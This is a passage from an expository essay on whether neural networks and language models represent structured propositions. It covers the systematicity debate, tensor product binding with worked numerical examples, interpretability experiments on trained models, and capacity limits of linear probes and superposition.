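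Making each node a pattern across many units does not give it the structure of a proposition, because the parts of the pattern need not represent anything. Building concepts from smaller features doesn't provide that structure either. The pattern for "cup" might include a feature for "has a handle", which is true of cups, but this feature is not part of the concept in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

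Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could represent structured propositions, since one can build a computer out of threshold units and have it manipulate symbols. They argued that in such a system the symbols explain how it thinks, and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either cannot explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one. The second outcome would defeat connectionism as a theory of the mind, but networks could still represent propositions, because they would do so by implementing the symbols.

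### Fillers and roles

Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that averaging the vectors of a sentence's words loses the sentence's compositional structure, so "Greg helped Laura" and "Laura helped Greg" get the same vector.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a remedy that some connectionists had proposed, using features such as "John-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object". These features distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". However, "Mary-as-object" and "Mary-as-subject" are unrelated features that share nothing but part of their names. A network could have one without the other, so systematicity is again an accident.

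Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the connectionist side, found a way to build such features out of reusable parts. He gave the full account in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). Each element of a structure is a filler, and each position is a role. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, one takes their tensor product, f ⊗ r, which means multiplying each entry of f by each entry of r and arranging the results in a grid. The representation of the whole structure is the sum over its pairs:

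T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

For example, let the fillers be Greg (1, 0), Laura (0, 1), nurse (2, 1) and physicist (1, 2), and let the roles be subject (1, 0) and occupation (1, 1). Each product is a grid of two rows and two columns, which the table shows with a semicolon between the rows.

| Proposition | Person ⊗ subject | Job ⊗ occupation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg is a nurse | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (2, 2; 1, 1) | (3, 2; 1, 1) |
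| Laura is a physicist | (0, 0; 1, 0) | (1, 1; 2, 2) | (1, 1; 3, 2) |
| Greg is a physicist | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (1, 1; 2, 2) | (2, 1; 2, 2) |
| Laura is a nurse | (0, 0; 1, 0) | (2, 2; 1, 1) | (2, 2; 2, 1) |

To find out which filler occupies a role, a procedure known as unbinding, we need a dual vector u for that role. Its product with its own role vector is 1, and its product with every other role vector is 0. Here the dual vector for the subject role is (1, −1), since 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. For the occupation role it is (0, 1). Multiplying T by the dual vector of role j gives

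T uⱼ = f₁(r₁·uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ·uⱼ) = fⱼ

because only the j-th term survives. For "Greg is a nurse", the subject is (3 − 2, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is Greg, and the occupation is (2, 1), which is nurse. If we used the subject's own role vector instead of its dual, we would get (3, 1), a mixture of Greg and nurse.

Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* notes that this is very likely if role vectors have at least as many entries as there are roles. Unbinding is then exact and needs only weighted sums, so a linear probe or a single layer of a network can do it.

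The same vector represents Greg in "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg is a physicist", and it would also represent him in "Laura helped Greg". A network that binds and unbinds in this way can represent bRa with the same vectors and operations it uses for aRb.

### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work* (1990). They considered it essential to the symbolic explanation that a constituent is present whenever the whole is present, just as writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "Mary". A tensor product representation does not meet this condition because the network contains only the sum. In the grid (3, 2; 1, 1), the 3 is the total of a 1 from Greg and a 2 from nurse, but it could equally be the total of 5 and −2. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the fillers are not really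 present in the network and so cannot affect what it does.

This objection is less damaging if the question is whether a network can use the parts of a proposition separately. A layer that computes weighted sums gives the same result for a sum of vectors as it would by processing each vector separately and adding the outputs, since W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. A later unit can therefore respond to Greg in the subject role whatever his occupation. To test whether the parts have causal effects, an experimenter can subtract Greg's part from the vector, add Laura's, and check whether the network then behaves as if the sentence had been about Laura. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that this only replaces one whole vector with another, but if the effect were precise and predictable, the parts would have most of the explanatory role that Fodor and McLaughlin wanted symbols to have.

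Their other objection has held up better. They wanted an explanation of why minds are always systematic, and Smolensky had shown only that a network can be. A network could use tensor products for some sentences and arbitrary vectors for others, and proving that a systematic network is possible doesn't establish what a network will actually learn. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's construction among many models offered as answers to the 1988 challenge, and adds that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

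### Two propositions in one vector

A passage usually contains more than one proposition. Suppose a network represents "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." by adding the two grids from the table. The total is (3, 2; 1, 1) + (1, 1; 3, 2) = (4, 3; 4, 3). For "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." the total is (2, 1; 2, 2) + (2, 2; 2, 1), which is also (4, 3; 4, 3). Unbinding the subject gives (1, 1), or Greg plus Laura, and unbinding the occupation gives (3, 3), or nurse plus physicist. Because the two totals are identical, no method could recover who has which job from the vector.

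The four propositions in the table have sixteen combinations of true and false. If we represent each combination by adding the grids of its true propositions, we get fifteen different totals, because only these two combinations have the same total. The loss grows quickly with the number of people. If ten people each have a different job, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten jobs, and all of them give the same total.

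Fodor and Pylyshyn had identified this problem with features like "John-as-agent" two years before Smolensky's paper. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add more specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, but then the number of features would approach the number of sentences. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even the more specific features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

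Tensor products allow a cheaper repair, which is to give each proposition a tag. A tag is a further vector that multiplies the proposition's whole grid. Let Greg's proposition have the tag (1, 0) and Laura's the tag (1, 1). The result has two grids, one for each entry of the tags:

| Passage | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist. | (4, 3; 4, 3) | (1, 1; 3, 2) |
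| Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse. | (4, 3; 4, 3) | (2, 2; 2, 1) |

The first grids are still the same, but the second grids differ. Since the tags have the same numbers as the two role vectors, their dual vectors are also (1, −1) and (0, 1). For the first passage, subtracting the second grid from the first gives (3, 2; 1, 1), the grid for "Greg is a nurse". Unbinding then recovers Greg and nurse as before. Experiments on language models have found vectors that work much like these tags.

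The tags can also have meanings of their own. If one tag stands for "cause" and another for "effect", the two "because" sentences get different vectors. Each whole proposition then fills a role in a larger structure, and propositions can be nested further in the same way.

Each new level of structure multiplies the number of entries by the length of its role or tag vectors. With fillers of 128 entries and roles of 4, one proposition takes up 512 numbers. An activation vector with 5,120 entries, as in Tulu-2-13b, would have room for ten propositions with linearly independent tags. To hold more without interference, a network must use shorter filler or role vectors.

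A network could instead use Greg as the role and bind "nurse" to him directly. The sum of nurse ⊗ Greg and physicist ⊗ Laura is (2, 1; 1, 2), and swapping the jobs changes it to (1, 2; 2, 1). This method works well for simple properties such as occupation and sex. It is harder to use for relations, because someone who loves Mary and hates Sally has two relations and two objects, and the network must again record which relation goes with which object.

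### Tensor products in trained networks

Language models aren't designed to use tensor products, but training might still produce vectors with this structure. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy tested this by fitting a tensor product formula to the vectors of a trained network. They specified which fillers and roles each input contains, and the fitting procedure found the filler and role vectors, along with a linear transformation applied to the result. The formula is simple enough that it won't necessarily fit an arbitrary set of vectors well.

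Zhang and McCoy first studied small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and finish with a single vector. The networks learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, each with twenty possible values. Zhang and McCoy then replaced the network's own vector with the formula's approximation and let the rest of the network produce its output. On average, 99.97 per cent of the outputs were still correct, which they call substitution accuracy. The approximation reproduced an average of 94 per cent of the variation in the vectors (R² = 0.94).

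The two measures can give different results. For the simplest type of network on the reversal task, R² was only 0.83, yet every substituted vector gave the correct output. The part of the vector that the formula missed evidently made no difference to the task.

Linear probes worked less well on two more complex types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. In the GRU that learned to reverse sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time, although the network always reversed the sequence correctly. The information must have been in the vector, but a single weighted sum could not fully extract it.

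For language, Zhang and McCoy filled one template, "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. This produced 29,645 sentences, such as "The nurse will help the physicist". They tested three embedding models, which are built to turn a sentence into one vector, and three language models. For the language models, they took the vector at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence.

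| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

The formula leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the language models' vectors unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this may be because training never optimised those vectors to represent whole sentences. Some of it could also come from particular combinations of words, which would be evidence that the parts are not represented independently. R² alone does not show how much each explanation contributes.

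Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the models use this structure. They gave the models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist". Researchers usually intervene by running the model on a second sentence with a different subject and copying an activation vector from one run into the other. Zhang and McCoy instead computed the replacement vector from the formula, changing only the filler of the subject role. The effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 across layers and token positions in all three models.

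They also tested the objection that "Mary-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object" might be unrelated features. They fitted the formula to the embedding models' vectors, leaving out every sentence with certain nouns as the subject or certain others as the object, and then applied it to sentences with those missing combinations. R² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for familiar combinations. If every pair of word and role had its own arbitrary vector, the formula would have had no basis for predicting the missing ones.

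### Beyond one template

A single subject-verb-object template cannot reveal the shared-role failure, because each vector represents one proposition in which each role occurs once. The template also has no negation. "The nurse will not help the physicist" has the same three filler-role pairs as the sentence without "not", so a complete representation would need something more to distinguish the two. Even a perfect fit would show that the vector encodes the sentence's content, but not whether the model treats it as true. And because Zhang and McCoy combined every subject with every object, the experiment did not test whether strongly correlated properties, such as being a nurse and being female, stay separate.

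In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied more varied sentences in seven language models. One of their examples is "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", which contains two propositions, each with its own subject and object. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the whole sentence from the vector at the full stop. In most cases, it reproduced more than half of these complex sentences word for word.

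The roles that best approximated these vectors were positions in the sentence, counted from both ends. Since "runner" and "sailor" occupy different positions, these roles distinguish the two subjects, much as tags would. McCoy and colleagues also used sentences of the form "the NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN", the form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's example about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. They could change one noun in the decoder's output, leaving the rest of the sentence as it was, by subtracting the vector for that noun in its position and adding the vector for another noun in the same position. The decoder was correct almost as often on the edited vectors as on unedited ones.

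This is good evidence that one vector can hold two propositions without mixing up their parts. However, the vector may hold something closer to a record of the words than to the propositions. Roles based on grammar gave a clearly worse approximation than roles based on position, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that the full stop's vector mainly captures word order. Word order can differ between sentences that express the same proposition, such as "The sailor hired the photographer" and "The photographer was hired by the sailor".

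For the complex sentences, the decoder often made fewer mistakes with the tensor product approximation than with the model's own vector. McCoy and colleagues interpret the model's vector as a noisy version of the same structure, with the approximation removing the noise.

They found stronger evidence of structure beyond word order in GPT-OSS-20B. They approximated the vectors of all the variable input tokens at every layer and let the model itself produce the answer. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and sentence rewriting. The best roles described positions in the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list that is the value of x". With these roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on every task.

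In the coding task, a letter's role includes a kind of tag, the name of its list, which distinguishes the second letter of list x from the second letter of list y. McCoy and colleagues moved letters from one list to the other by changing their roles, and 95 per cent of these edits had the right effect on the output. Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98 per cent of the time. For example, they could move "clever" in "The spy helped the clever poet" so that the model behaved as if the spy were clever. Across 31 types of edit in the six tasks, the average success rate was 90 per cent. This is the experiment needed to address the dispute over constituents, and its results favour Smolensky on whether the parts have predictable effects.

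The edits also show that a model can spread one piece of structure across several tokens. McCoy and colleagues could usually replace a word by altering only the vector at that word's own token. To change a word's role, they had to alter the vectors at other tokens too, and success dropped substantially when they did not. Changing which job goes with Greg may therefore require editing many vectors, even if the model represents the proposition in an orderly way.

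The method limits these conclusions in two ways. First, the researchers chose the roles by hand, and a successful approximation may contain more distinctions than the network makes. For example, if a network recorded only positions from the left, roles defined by position from both ends would fit it equally well. Second, the fitted formula describes the vectors but does not explain how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network ever multiplies a filler by a role.

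McCoy and colleagues' experiments with small networks bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for an explanation of why systematicity should be necessary. Four types of network learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, and tensor products with positional roles approximated all of them well. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, however, an approximation that ignored position also worked well. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, so the networks didn't need to keep it. Structure seems to arise when training rewards it, which is a weaker kind of explanation than Fodor and McLaughlin wanted.

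### Tests of systematic behaviour

Researchers can also test a network's systematicity by its behaviour, training it on some combinations and checking its answers on others. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions they call for. "Jump twice", for example, requires the output JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best networks got more than 99 per cent of the rest right.

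The result was very different when the missing combinations followed a pattern. In one test, the training examples included "jump" only on its own, but included the full range of commands for other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who understands "twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was the restricted command, accuracy reached 90 per cent, probably because many other commands in the training examples also involve turning left. The networks' success depended on the statistics of the training examples, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted.

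*Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) later showed that a different kind of training can remove most of this failure. Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. The network therefore had to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them in new ways. Its error rate fell below 1 per cent on the SCAN tests with new combinations of familiar words. In an experiment with an invented language, it performed about as well as human participants, who answered correctly roughly 80 per cent of the time, and it made similar mistakes. But when SCAN required longer outputs than any in training, the network got every answer wrong.

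Language models can handle longer outputs if they work in steps. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues had a model break each SCAN command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model got at least 99 per cent of the commands right, including the long ones, with 14 examples in its prompts. When it reasoned step by step without first dividing up the command, it got only 16 per cent right.

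With about one example in its prompt, GPT-OSS-20B, the model in McCoy and colleagues' editing experiments, got more than 96 per cent of answers right in arithmetic, code execution, changes of tense and question formation. It scored 94 per cent when turning active sentences into passive ones and 76 per cent on syllogisms. These scores are harder to interpret than SCAN's because Lake and Baroni controlled everything their networks had seen, whereas a language model's training text is so large that it may contain many sentences very similar to any test sentence. McCoy and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by withholding combinations from the fitted formula instead of from the model. In almost all of their small networks, and in the language models' vectors for lists and two-clause sentences, the formula predicted the withheld combinations much better than it could have if each word-role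 pair had its own arbitrary vector.

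## How many propositions can vary freely in one vector?

A tensor product needs hundreds of numbers for one proposition because it encodes the proposition's parts. A vector that only records which propositions on a fixed list are true needs far fewer. If the list has k logically independent propositions and one linear probe reads each, the vector must have d ≥ k entries to encode all 2^k combinations of truth values.

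### Counting regions

A linear probe classifies a proposition as true where w·h + b is above zero. The points where the sum equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line if the vectors have two entries and a plane if they have three. Together, the probes' hyperplanes divide the space into regions. All vectors in a region give the same readings, so the number of regions is the number of combinations of truth values that the probes can distinguish.

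For example, three probes could each read one proposition from a vector with two entries, (x, y). The first reads P, "Greg is a nurse", as true where x > 0. The second reads Q, "Greg is male", as true where y > 0. The third reads R, "Greg is left-handed", as true where x + y > 1. The table gives a sample point for each combination of truth values.

| P | Q | R | Sample point |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | (1, 1) |
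| true | true | false | (0.2, 0.2) |
| true | false | true | (3, −1) |
| true | false | false | (0.5, −1) |
| false | true | true | (−1, 3) |
| false | true | false | (−1, 0.5) |
| false | false | true | none |
| false | false | false | (−1, −1) |

If neither x nor y is above zero, their sum cannot be above 1, so no vector encodes a left-handed person who is neither a nurse nor male. This has the same effect as a Carnapian meaning postulate, "Anyone left-handed is a nurse or male", although nobody chose it. Moving the lines can change which combination is missing, but at least one of the eight always is. Two lines make at most four regions, and a third line crosses each of them at most once, so it splits at most three regions in two, giving at most seven.

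The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let N(k, d) be the largest number of regions that k hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. When we add the last hyperplane, the others cut it into at most N(k − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Therefore

N(k, d) = N(k − 1, d) + N(k − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is

N(k, d) = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k. Adding C(k, i) for every i from 0 to k gives 2^k, so the total falls short whenever d is smaller than k. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, use this count to prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions. And k dimensions are enough, since each proposition can have an entry of its own, as in McCulloch and Pitts's scheme.

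For ten propositions, which have 1,024 combinations, the limits are as follows.

| Dimensions | Most combinations that ten linear probes can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 176 |
| 5 | 638 |
| 9 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

A vector with one dimension fewer than the number of propositions can encode all but one combination of their truth values, but the share it can encode soon falls as more propositions are added. An activation vector with 5,120 entries, as in Tulu-2-13b, could encode every combination of up to 5,120 propositions. With 10,241 propositions, it could encode at most half of the combinations, and with 20,480, fewer than one in 10^1,000.

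### Ways around the limit

The limit depends on the probes being linear. A single number from 0 to 7 can encode all eight combinations of three propositions' truth values in its three binary digits. But the last digit is 1 for 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it changes seven times between 0 and 7, and a linear probe's reading can change only once. Extracting the digit takes at least one more layer of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues discuss representations like this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and suspect that they are generally inefficient for neural networks. A small error in the number can also flip several truth values. And a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so it cannot encode every combination of more than 16 propositions, however a network reads it.

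A language model can also spread propositions across tokens. A passage of 200 tokens gives Tulu-2-13b 200 activation vectors at each layer, or about a million numbers. One vector could encode Greg's occupation and another Laura's, and the model can use both when it processes a later token. The limit for a single vector still applies when one vector has to encode every proposition, as when a researcher decodes a whole sentence from the vector at its full stop.

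Neither method helps a network that has to keep more than d propositions in one vector and read them linearly. Such a network cannot represent some combinations of truth values, which matters little if those combinations almost never occur.

### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to encode more features than they have dimensions if few features are active at once. They called this superposition. In their smallest example, the network compresses five features into two numbers and then has to restore all five. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes these two steps as x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where f is the list of features, W contains one direction per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

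The solution depended on how often the features were active. When they were usually active, the network encoded the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not encode the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it encoded four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it encoded all five in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

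Suppose the pentagon's five features are propositions, and each true one adds a vector of length 1 in its own direction. The probe for each proposition uses that proposition's direction as its weights. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a true proposition adds 0.31 to the readings for its two neighbours and −0.81 to the readings for the other two.

| True propositions | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
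|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the probes are right if only one proposition is true or if two neighbours are. When 1 and 3 are true, they report that 2 is true and that 1 and 3 are false. When all five are true, the vectors sum to zero, so the probes give the same result as when none is true. The probes read 16 of the 32 combinations correctly, which is the maximum number of regions that five lines can form in a plane (1 + 5 + 10). Superposition doesn't get around this limit, but it leaves open which combinations a network misreads.

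### How much room superposition provides

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. If at most s of k propositions are true at once, about s·log(k/s) dimensions are enough to recover which ones are true. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals that are mostly zeros from few measurements. But it requires a non-linear decoder, which finds, among all the lists of values that could have produced the vector, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

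Linear probes need considerably more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that about s²·log k dimensions are enough for k propositions with s true at once, and that no arrangement can do much better. For a million propositions with ten true at once, s²·log k is about 1,380, compared with about 115 for s·log(k/s), before constant factors. The lower bound also covers true-or-false features, and adding a bias and a standard activation function such as ReLU to the probe makes no real difference.

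The square comes from interference. If any two directions overlap by at most μ, then s true propositions can together shift another proposition's reading by up to s·μ. This shift must stay below 1/2 for a cut-off halfway between 0 and 1 to work, so μ must be below 1/(2s). Random directions overlap by at most μ if d is a few times (log k)/μ², which makes d proportional to s²·log k. With d = 5,120 and at most five true propositions, this argument guarantees room for more than 300,000 propositions. With ten true at once, it guarantees room for only 24, fewer than the 5,120 that could have perpendicular directions.

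These guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Usually, some of it cancels out. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.014, so ten true propositions typically shift another reading by about 0.04, well below the cut-off. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a capacity that grows exponentially with d/s when d is much larger than s·log s. This is higher than the bound that Garg and colleagues prove, presumably because the derivation allows errors on a few unlucky combinations. The paper also finds that, in this regime, a layer that can recover the features can also compute whether several are all present, with no further loss of capacity. However, putting the cut-off at the midpoint reduces the number of features the layer can handle to its fourth root, for example from a trillion to a thousand.

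The propositions' own directions need not even be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that a feature adds from the vector that a probe uses to read it, and only require each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that the other features add. They construct a case in which all the added vectors point in almost the same direction, yet linear probes can read every feature. The "nurse" and "male" vectors at the beginning, which lean away from each other, are a small example of the same thing. (If the added vectors and the probe vectors all have a length close to 1, near-perpendicular directions are necessary after all.)

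### What superposition gives up

Suppose a network can reliably represent up to five true propositions at once, out of 1,000. It can then represent about 8 trillion of the roughly 10^301 possible combinations of truth values. Any five propositions can still take all 32 combinations of truth values, as long as the other 995 are false. Ordinary language seems to have this kind of local independence. The full set is not independent, though, because once five propositions are true, the network can't reliably represent a sixth as true.

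Whether this matters depends on what the network has to record. Garg and colleagues point out that a piece of text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts, so most features should be inactive. But a feature can be inactive either because the text denies a proposition or because it doesn't mention it. A "nurse" feature would be zero both for a passage that says Greg is not a nurse and for one that never mentions his job. To tell them apart, the network needs another value or another feature for the denial. Denials then count towards s, so a description that settled the truth of all 1,000 propositions would not be sparse.

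Superposition also affects some combinations of propositions more than others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that expected interference depends on how much two features overlap and how often the interfering one is present. A network can therefore pack rare features closely with little expected interference, while frequent or important features tend to get directions that overlap less with others. If the directions for two rare propositions overlap heavily, the network will make few errors on average, but those errors will be concentrated in passages where both are true. Average accuracy would not reveal them, just as it can hide errors about male nurses.

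Using many features is harder than storing them. A next layer with 5,120 units applies only 5,120 linear readouts, as Garg and colleagues note, so it cannot extract hundreds of thousands of propositions one by one. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two constructions for computing with features in superposition. One, by Hänni and colleagues, handles circuits about d^1.5 features wide, and the other, by Adler and Shavit, comes close to d². Both allow far more features than dimensions, but not exponentially many. The same paper cites an experiment in which Kong and colleagues improved networks' performance by reducing interference without adding parameters, which suggests that overlap between features impairs performance.

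### What new combinations require

The capacity results show what a vector can hold if someone chooses suitable directions and probes. A network must also handle combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. Uselis and colleagues ask what properties its vectors need for linear probes trained on some combinations to work on all the others.

They state three conditions. Divisibility requires that every combination of concept values has a vector that the probes read as that combination. Transferability requires that probes trained on any allowed subset of the combinations read all of them correctly. Stability requires that probes trained on different allowed subsets assign each input the same probabilities. For k concepts with two values each, the theorem covers two kinds of allowed subset. One is any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. The other is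 a single combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, these subsets contain 513 and 11 combinations respectively.

If a network meets these conditions, and the probes learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss (the usual way to train a classifier), each of its vectors must be a sum with one component for each concept. The change in a vector when a concept switches from one value to the other must also be perpendicular to the change for every other concept.

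The earlier encoding of "nurse" as (1, 0) and "male" as (−0.6, 0.8) shows what goes wrong when directions are additive but not perpendicular. A probe with weights (1, 0.75) reads "nurse" correctly in all four cases. But suppose a probe is trained on only three of them. Gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The table shows the resulting "nurse" probes.

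| Combination left out of training | Probe weights | Cut-off | Reading of the missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| male nurse | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4, wrong |
| nurse who is not male | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.8, correct |
| man who is not a nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0, correct |
| neither | (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0, wrong |

The four training sets don't all produce the same probe, and two of them produce a probe that fails on the missing case. If "male" were (0, 1) instead, every training set would produce a probe with weights of (1, 0) and a cut-off of 0.5, which would always be right.

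The general proof uses the training sets that contain one combination, the centre, and its k neighbours. In each set, exactly one example has a different value for "nurse" from all the others. If we scale the scores so that the nearest examples on the two sides get +1 and −1, this lone example must score exactly +1 or −1, because it is the only one on its side. Any combination can be the lone example in some allowed set, and stability makes the probe the same for all these sets. So every combination scores exactly +1 or −1 for "nurse", whatever the values of the other concepts.

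A maximum-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two groups of examples. Uselis and colleagues compare two training sets whose centres differ only in "nurse", and show that this line must join the two centres. All such lines point along the probe's weights and have the same length, so making someone a nurse always adds the same vector. The representation is therefore additive. Changing the person's sex must not change the score for "nurse", so the "male" vector is perpendicular to the "nurse" vector. Conversely, additive and perpendicular components guarantee in this setting that the probes generalise.

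This result is compatible with the finding that directions need not be perpendicular, because that finding assumes the network always uses the same well-chosen readout, whereas this one requires every allowed training set to lead to the same readout. This stability requirement is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. Their theorem also treats the network as fixed while the probes are retrained, but a real network learns its representation and readout together from one set of data. Taken literally, the theorem rules out superposition, since k perpendicular changes need k dimensions. A network with more features than dimensions can satisfy the perpendicularity condition only approximately.

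### Measurements on image models

Uselis and colleagues tested how close existing models come to this structure. They studied the model families CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Each of the main image collections varies four to seven concepts, such as an object's shape, colour, size and position. One collection, dSprites, contains 180,000 images that cover every combination of six concepts.

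To find the component for a value such as "red", they averaged the vectors of all the images with that value. They then discarded whatever their probes did not use, rescaled the rest so that no direction dominated, and measured how much of the remaining variation the sums of components could explain. This share (R²) was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trained models, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

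These scores show some additive structure, but they are hard to interpret beyond that. Uselis and colleagues invent a two-concept example in which the vectors contain no information about the second concept, and the R² is still 0.564 after rescaling. A middling score could therefore mean that every concept is roughly additive, or that some are additive and others aren't.

The results on angles are clearer. The average similarity (the absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions) between components of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. Within a concept, it was 0.53 to 0.55. The untrained result shows that a large vector alone doesn't make the directions of different concepts nearly perpendicular. Random directions in vectors of these sizes (384 to 1,280 entries) would have an average similarity of only 0.02 to 0.04, so training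 reduces the overlap between concepts without removing it.

The models with more additive vectors also generalised better. The researchers trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three main collections, models with a higher R² had higher accuracy, and the untrained model scored low on both. The pattern held when the researchers varied the share of combinations used for training, though it flattened where most models were already close to perfect. This agrees with the theorem, but it only compares existing models, and a better model might have both advantages for some other reason. Making a model's vectors more additive and then retesting it would provide more direct evidence.

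The concepts in these experiments are properties in images, not propositions. When an image contains a single object, "the object is red" is close to an atomic proposition, and a list of properties describes the object well. With two objects, the list doesn't specify which one is red. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their concept lists cannot capture how properties attach to objects or how objects relate to each other.

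### Mutually exclusive values

An object usually has at most one colour, and a person at most one job or nationality, so a vector doesn't need room for every combination of these values. The theorem requires perpendicular components for different concepts, such as colour and shape, but not for values of the same concept, such as red and blue.

Two mutually exclusive propositions fit in one dimension. For example, "this spot is red" could be true where x is above 0.5 and "this spot is green" where x is below −0.5, with other colours in between. No number is in both ranges, so the spot can be red, green or neither, which are the three cases that Wittgenstein's notion of exclusion allows. The pairs of opposite directions that Elhage and colleagues describe work similarly.

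Linear probes cannot make three colours mutually exclusive. Each probe classifies all the vectors on one side of a hyperplane as true. Two such regions are disjoint only if their boundaries are parallel and they extend in opposite directions, and a third region cannot extend in the opposite direction to both. So if three or more exclusive propositions each have their own linear probe, some vectors will always be classified as true for two of them at once.

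Suppose red is (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. If each probe uses its colour's vector as its weights, the right colour scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so a cut-off of 0.25 works. But the sum of red and green, (0.5, 0.87), scores 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the probes classify it as both red and green. The network can avoid this contradiction by never producing such a vector, or by comparing the scores and choosing the highest, as a softmax layer does. An experimenter who wants to turn a red spot green must subtract the vector for red as well as add the one for green.

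An equilateral triangle is a regular simplex, a set of points that are all the same distance apart. Four such points form a tetrahedron, and n points need n − 1 dimensions. If the distances don't have to be equal, n points can fit in fewer dimensions.

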